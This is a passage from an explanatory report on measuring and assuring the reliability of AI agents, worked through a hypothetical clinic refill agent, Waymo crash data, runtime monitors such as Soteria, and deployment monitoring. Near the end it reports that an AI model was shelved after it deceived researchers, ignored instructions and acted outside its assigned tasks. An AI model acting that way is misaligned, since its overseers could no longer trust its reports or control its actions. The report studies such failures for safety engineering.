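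Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so they need another way to stay safe after an error. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, applied Simplex to groups of F-16s flown by neural networks. They proved that the aircraft would not collide, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Their method checks the backup's behaviour during the flight, so nobody has to verify it in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs of this kind, in which the system can return at any time to the last path it calculated to be safe.

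Some systems can stop safely in one situation but not in another. A driverless car can wait in a car park, but when Waymo's taxis stopped during the San Francisco power cut, they blocked traffic. The refill agent can safely leave most requests until morning, but not one from a patient who takes their last epilepsy tablet tonight. The temporary supply in the table is a small Simplex backup, since it follows a fixed rule and needs no language model. It can go wrong too, for instance if the hospital has just halved the dose. Doctors should decide in advance which drugs it covers, for how many days, and which recent changes rule it out.

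### The cost in completed tasks

A safeguard that blocks an action may prevent harm but leave the task unfinished. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed with and without several safeguards. Completed tasks include those in which the agent broke a rule.

| Safeguard and model | Tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, gpt-4o-mini (Reddy and colleagues) | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
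| Fixed rules (Reddy and colleagues) | Shop | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Three tools that block actions, Claude Opus 4.6 | Shop | 53.5% | 35.1–44.7% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Shop | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Files and documents | 30.2% | 18.6% |
| Cordon, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Customer service | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| AgentRewind, GPT-5.4 | Engineering | 62.2% | 87.8% |

The fixed rules didn't help in the shop, where the tools already reject forbidden requests. The small drop there is within the noise, and a bug in the rules explains much of it.

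The results for Opus 4.6 come from *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026). In the system it describes, also called Soteria, the agent writes a plan, and a program checks the plan against formal rules before the agent acts. A monitor then blocks any action that breaks a rule, and the plan shows the agent how to continue. The three other tools only judge individual actions, and all of them reduced the number of shop tasks Opus 4.6 completed, which suggests that an agent needs help to recover after a block.

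The drop on files and documents is less bad than it looks. Without Soteria, Opus 4.6 completed 13 of 43 tasks but broke a rule in eight of them. With Soteria, it completed eight and broke no rules. However, the researchers measured violations using the same rules Soteria enforces, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed, and harm that no rule described would not have counted. Soteria also roughly doubled the cost of a shop or airline task for Opus 4.6, because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

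Small models may be especially bad at recovering after an action is blocked. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used two small open models both as agents and as checkers of their own actions. The checker caught up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the agents recovered from a block in 21% of cases at best and almost never at worst. In most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. The checks also made each run use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. A clinic with a limited model should therefore plan for a person to finish most blocked cases.

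### Dose limits for the refill agent

Suppose one in ten of the agent's wrong requests is dangerous, meaning that it would give a patient the wrong drug or dose. Fixed dose limits, in software between the agent and the record, stop 80% of these. The share of errors that become dangerous failures is then:

10% × 20% = 2%

Both figures are invented. The table applies them to the errors left by each of the checkers described earlier.

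| Checker | Errors left per day | Dangerous failures per 100,000 requests, no limits | With dose limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 36 | 7.2 |
| Errors unrelated to the agent's | 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| Errors correlated with the agent's | 1.44 | 14.4 | 2.88 |

The table leaves out the 0.42 errors a day that the pharmacist misses among the deferred requests. If 2% of those are dangerous failures too, they add 0.84 per 100,000, and every combination misses the clinic's target of at most one per 100,000. The best combination, which uses the checker with unrelated errors, reaches 1.56. It is the only one that meets the target when these errors are left out.

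The limits will also block some correct prescriptions. A patient who has taken morphine for years may need a dose that would kill someone else. Blocked requests should therefore go to the pharmacist, who can approve an exception, and the agent should have no way to approve one itself.

Dose limits may stop less than 80% of the dangerous errors that a checker misses. The limits and most checkers will catch a dose that is ten times too high, but both may miss 20 mg for a patient who needs 10 mg if those are both common doses. Suppose that, of every ten dangerous errors, eight are outside the limits and two are within them. The correlated checker misses four of the ten. If those four include both of the errors within the limits, the limits will stop only the other two, or 50%. The rate of dangerous failures would then be 7.2 per 100,000, the same as with the limits alone. The clinic should check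 for this by testing its dose limits on the errors that its checker missed.

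## Deciding whether to deploy, and monitoring afterwards

The clinic has an estimate of what each safeguard stops and must now decide whether the whole system is safe enough for patients. In other industries, engineers set out the reasoning for such a decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Safety cases

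*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. The clinic needs the second kind. Its main claim might be that, with this version of the model and these checks, at most one wrong drug or dose reaches a patient per 100,000 repeat-prescription requests.

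A good safety case also lists the known reasons it might be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this for a company it calls RobotCorp. One defeater is that two claims rely on the same evaluation method, so a flaw in it would undermine both. Another is that employees may change their behaviour unpredictably as they keep using agents. This second defeater remains open, and more evidence won't resolve it. A safety case can still be acceptable with an open defeater, but the person who approves the system should know about it.

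The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and this can make them careless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the accident (2009) found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The clinic should therefore ask someone with nothing to gain from the refill agent to look for defeaters.

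### The refill agent's numbers

The clinic's case rests mainly on a calculation that combines the invented figures used so far. Out of 100,000 requests, the agent gets 1,200 wrong. It defers 840 of these to the pharmacist, and the other 360 go to the checker. With the dose limits in place, 2% of the errors that the pharmacist or the checker misses become dangerous failures.

If the checker's errors are unrelated to the agent's, it misses 10%. If the pharmacist also catches everything, the number of dangerous failures per 100,000 requests is:

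360 × 10% × 2% = 0.72

This meets the target of one. If the checker's errors are correlated with the agent's, it misses 40%:

360 × 40% × 2% = 2.88

A pharmacist who misses 5% of the deferred errors adds:

840 × 5% × 2% = 0.84

| | Pharmacist misses none | Pharmacist misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Checker misses 10% | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| Checker misses 40% | 2.88 | 3.72 |

The agent is the same in all four cases, but only one meets the target, and it has little room for error. With a perfect pharmacist, the checker can miss at most 14% of the errors it sees. With the better checker, the pharmacist can miss at most 1.7%. She is unlikely to do that well, given how often clinicians in experiments accepted wrong advice. If she missed half, the total would be about nine.

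The deferral figure matters just as much. The best confidence score in the studies described earlier would catch about 54% of errors, not the 70% assumed here. The checker would then receive 552 errors instead of 360, and the best case would rise from 0.72 to 1.1. The totals also assume that the pharmacist catches every error the checker sends her. If she missed 5% of them, the better checker's total would rise by another 0.32.

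An outline of the safety case could set these assumptions beside the evidence for them.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets at most 1.2% of requests wrong | Results on past requests, covering every drug it may renew | It may fail on new kinds of letter |
| Deferral catches 70% of errors | Confidence scores taken before each change | No method in earlier studies would do this well |
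| The pharmacist misses almost nothing | Planted errors, and records of how long reviews take | Her attention may fall as she gets used to the agent |
| The checker misses at most 10% | Its results on the agent's real errors | Both models may misread the same records |
| Dose limits stop 80% of dangerous errors | Their results on errors the checker missed | A wrong dose can be a common one |
| The agent has no other way to change records | Attempts to find one | Someone may leave a password in a file |

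The clinic can test these claims much faster than the whole system, which would take 300 days to test by the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the pharmacist misses less than 1.7% of errors, she would have to catch all of about 180, which is how many the agent defers in three weeks. If the checker misses 10% of the agent's real errors, showing that it misses less than 14% would take about 250 of them, or ten weeks of trial running. The clinic would still be relying on the multiplication, which assumes that the dose limits work as well on errors the other checks miss as on other errors.

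### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are probably the best-measured case of an AI system that acts without a person approving each decision. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

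| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The Waymo counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human rates come from police records for the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. The comparison leaves out freeways.

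Waymo assumes that human drivers don't report 32% of their injury crashes to the police. Without this assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The result has been stable, however. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers that found an 80% reduction over 7.1 million miles.

The figure for serious crashes rests on only three events. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%, even if we treat the human rate as exact. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths, and driving that far would show only that the cars were no worse than people.

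#### Independent checks

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, approached the reporting problem differently. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

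That reduction is an average, and it was much larger in Phoenix (76%) than in San Francisco (35%). There were only three crashes with cyclists, so the interval for those ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. No one died in a Waymo crash during the study period, but human drivers would have only about one fatal crash over that distance on average, and a one in three chance of having none.

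Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements about reporting were subjective. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues also point out that beating the human average doesn't make a car "safe", since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Impact NYC claimed in a report that Waymo's cars have more serious crashes per mile than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. Waymo's own data come from other cities, where human drivers' rate of serious crashes ranges from 0.10 to 0.39 per million miles, so a comparison with New York has to account for large differences between cities.

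#### Faults that every car shares

Waymo's crash rates are low, but its cars have repeatedly shown systematic faults. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how its cars predict other road users' behaviour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out. The rule against blocking buses predated the update but had not caused this problem before. Waymo's monitoring detected the first case on 22 September, and the company finished correcting all 3,067 cars eight weeks later.

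In 2026 Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five events in Phoenix on one day in April and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. Independent random errors would almost never cluster like this. Waymo took the cars off the freeways, updated the software in June and sent them back.

The correction did not prevent further incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California barred the cars from its freeways. ABC News reports in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) that Waymo must show that the cars can respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before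 they return. Waymo has recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars and, as an interim remedy, is keeping them off freeways everywhere.

The closed-lane incidents in October and November would not have appeared in Waymo's crash comparison, because none caused a collision and the comparison excludes freeways. The comparison also doesn't count the traffic jams during the San Francisco power cut. A clinic that counted only injured patients would similarly miss errors that injured no one and disruptions to its service.

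#### What carries over to software agents

The clinic can copy these studies by defining a failure in advance, counting requests as well as errors, and comparing the agent with people who handle similar cases. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other driverless car companies publish no mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Reports of agents deleting databases similarly omit how many tasks the agents ran.

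The clinic can also restrict the agent while working on a fix, as Waymo does with its cars. On the day an empty Waymo car drove into flood water in April 2026, the company restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). With a switch that removes a single drug from the agent's list, the clinic could respond just as quickly.

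Waymo's low crash rates, however, are not evidence that language-model agents are reliable. Its software does one job, and the company owns every car and decides when to change the software. A clinic that rents a commercial model has much less control. Crashes are also hard to miss, while a patient may take a wrong dose for months without anyone noticing. Police records of human drivers' crashes give Waymo a benchmark, but there is no equivalent record of doctors' prescribing errors.

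Even with cars' advantages, the data are slow to collect and hard to compare. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Medical deployments

There is less evidence from medicine, and most of it concerns AI systems that advise clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The tool used an OpenAI model to read a clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible serious problem, but the clinician made every decision.

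The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But 3.8% of patients in the AI group later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI took part in the study, so a replication by someone else would be useful.

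A larger trial in Sweden, MASAI, followed patients for longer. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. About 106,000 women had mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, an AI system rated the risk, then two radiologists read the higher-risk scans and one read the rest. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The main outcome was the number of cancers that doctors found between screenings, including those the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%.

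MASAI's results are encouraging for the clinic's plan to use an AI system to direct a person's attention. But a radiologist read every scan in the trial, whereas no person reads most of the refill agent's prescriptions. Neither study would have detected a failure that affects one patient in 100,000.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The developer must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that the EU institutions agreed in May delays it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The refill agent would probably fall in the second group,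 as a medical device.

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it, and its likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. A plan like this could cover retraining the refill agent's model on newer records. Writing one for a commercial provider's next model would be much harder, because nobody at the clinic has seen that model.

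The *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and treats validity and reliability as the basis for a system's other good qualities.

Unlike the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, none of these rules sets a maximum failure rate. The clinic could comply with all of them and still have to choose and defend its own target.

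### Releasing the agent in stages

When Waymo enters a new city, it tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The clinic could also expand in stages, with conditions for moving from each stage to the next.

The first step would be shadow running, in which the agent drafts a renewal for every request but changes nothing, and the doctors work as usual without seeing the drafts. A pharmacist then examines every case where the agent and the doctor disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree. In a month of 30,000 requests, about 108 errors would reach the checker. The checker would miss about 11 of them if its errors were unrelated to the agent's and about 43 if they were correlated, so a month is enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth. Shadow running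 can't show how the pharmacist will behave once she depends on the agent.

The agent could then handle 5% of requests, or 50 a day. Whether this protects patients depends on how the clinic discovers a fault. Suppose the agent always gets one drug wrong, and that drug accounts for one request in 1,000. If staff need to see three errors to recognise the pattern, three patients get the wrong medicine whatever the agent's share, and a small share only delays the discovery. But if the first complaint takes two weeks to arrive, full use would affect about 14 patients in that time, and the 5% share probably one at most.

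Utah has begun something similar with real patients. In January 2026, Politico reported that the state was letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system can act without them. By the rule of three, 250 reviews without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. That many reviews is a reasonable test for common misconceptions, but 1.2% is far above the refill agent's target error rate.

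### Noticing when the failure rate rises

Once the agent is in full use, the clinic needs to know quickly if it gets worse. An ordinary statistical test run every day will eventually give a false alarm. A sequential test avoids this by updating one score after each result.

Suppose a pharmacist checks the agent's drafts for 50 random requests a day. The clinic expects 1.2% to be wrong and wants an alarm if the rate doubles to 2.4%. The score starts at 1, and each result multiplies it by how much more likely that result is at the higher rate:

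wrong draft: 2.4% / 1.2% = 2

correct draft: 97.6% / 98.8% ≈ 0.988

The clinic investigates if the score reaches 100. As long as the true error rate stays at or below 1.2%, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the rate had doubled at the start, the score would typically reach 100 after about 1,000 drafts, or 20 days.

After a long run of good results, the score would be so close to zero that a later rise in errors would take months to show. The usual solution is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This version, which statisticians call CUSUM, detects a rise in errors quickly whenever it happens, but at these settings it will give a false alarm every year or two.

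The same method is too slow for the failures that matter most. Suppose the rate of dangerous failures rose from one to ten per 100,000 requests. A test for this change would take about a month to raise an alarm, and by then about three patients would have received the wrong drug or dose. The clinic should investigate every such case immediately and use the sequential test on the more common errors that its checks catch.

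A systematic error may also barely change the overall error rate. If a drug appeared in one of every 1,000 requests and the agent started to get it wrong every time, the rate would rise only from 1.2% to about 1.3%. Waymo's closed-lane incidents stood out because several cars made the same error on the same day. The clinic could likewise look for repeated errors with the same drug, hospital or type of letter.

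Staff also need an easy way to report errors, including those that someone caught in time, and the clinic should pass the reports on to the developer and other users. The clinic should also record the number of requests so that it can calculate an error rate. If requests doubled and it counted only errors, an agent whose error rate hadn't changed would seem to be getting worse. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported incidents involving driverless cars with the miles driven in California. The monthly count rose slightly while the rate per mile fell slightly, though neither trend was distinguishable from chance.

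### When the model changes

Waymo's school bus fault shows that an update can make earlier evidence out of date. The company hadn't changed the rule about blocking buses, but a change elsewhere in the software made the rule dangerous. Similarly, a new model in the refill agent could misread a letter that the old model had always read correctly.

The dose limits, backups and access restrictions work the same way with any model. But the agent's error rate, the accuracy of its confidence scores and the overlap between its errors and the checker's depend on the particular pair of models. Even if a new agent makes fewer errors, more of them could get past the checker. For example, if a new model halved the agent's errors but the checker missed 40% of them instead of 10%, twice as many would get through. The clinic should repeat the shadow running after any change to the agent's model or the checker's,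 and keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

A more capable model can be less suitable for deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

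These failures look more like misalignment than ordinary mistakes, and a test that only counted completed tasks might have missed them. OpenAI set its own standard and judged its own model against it, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. The clinic will be in a similar position when a better model could save the pharmacist hours a day. Before running the tests, the clinic should write down which results would make it refuse the new model.
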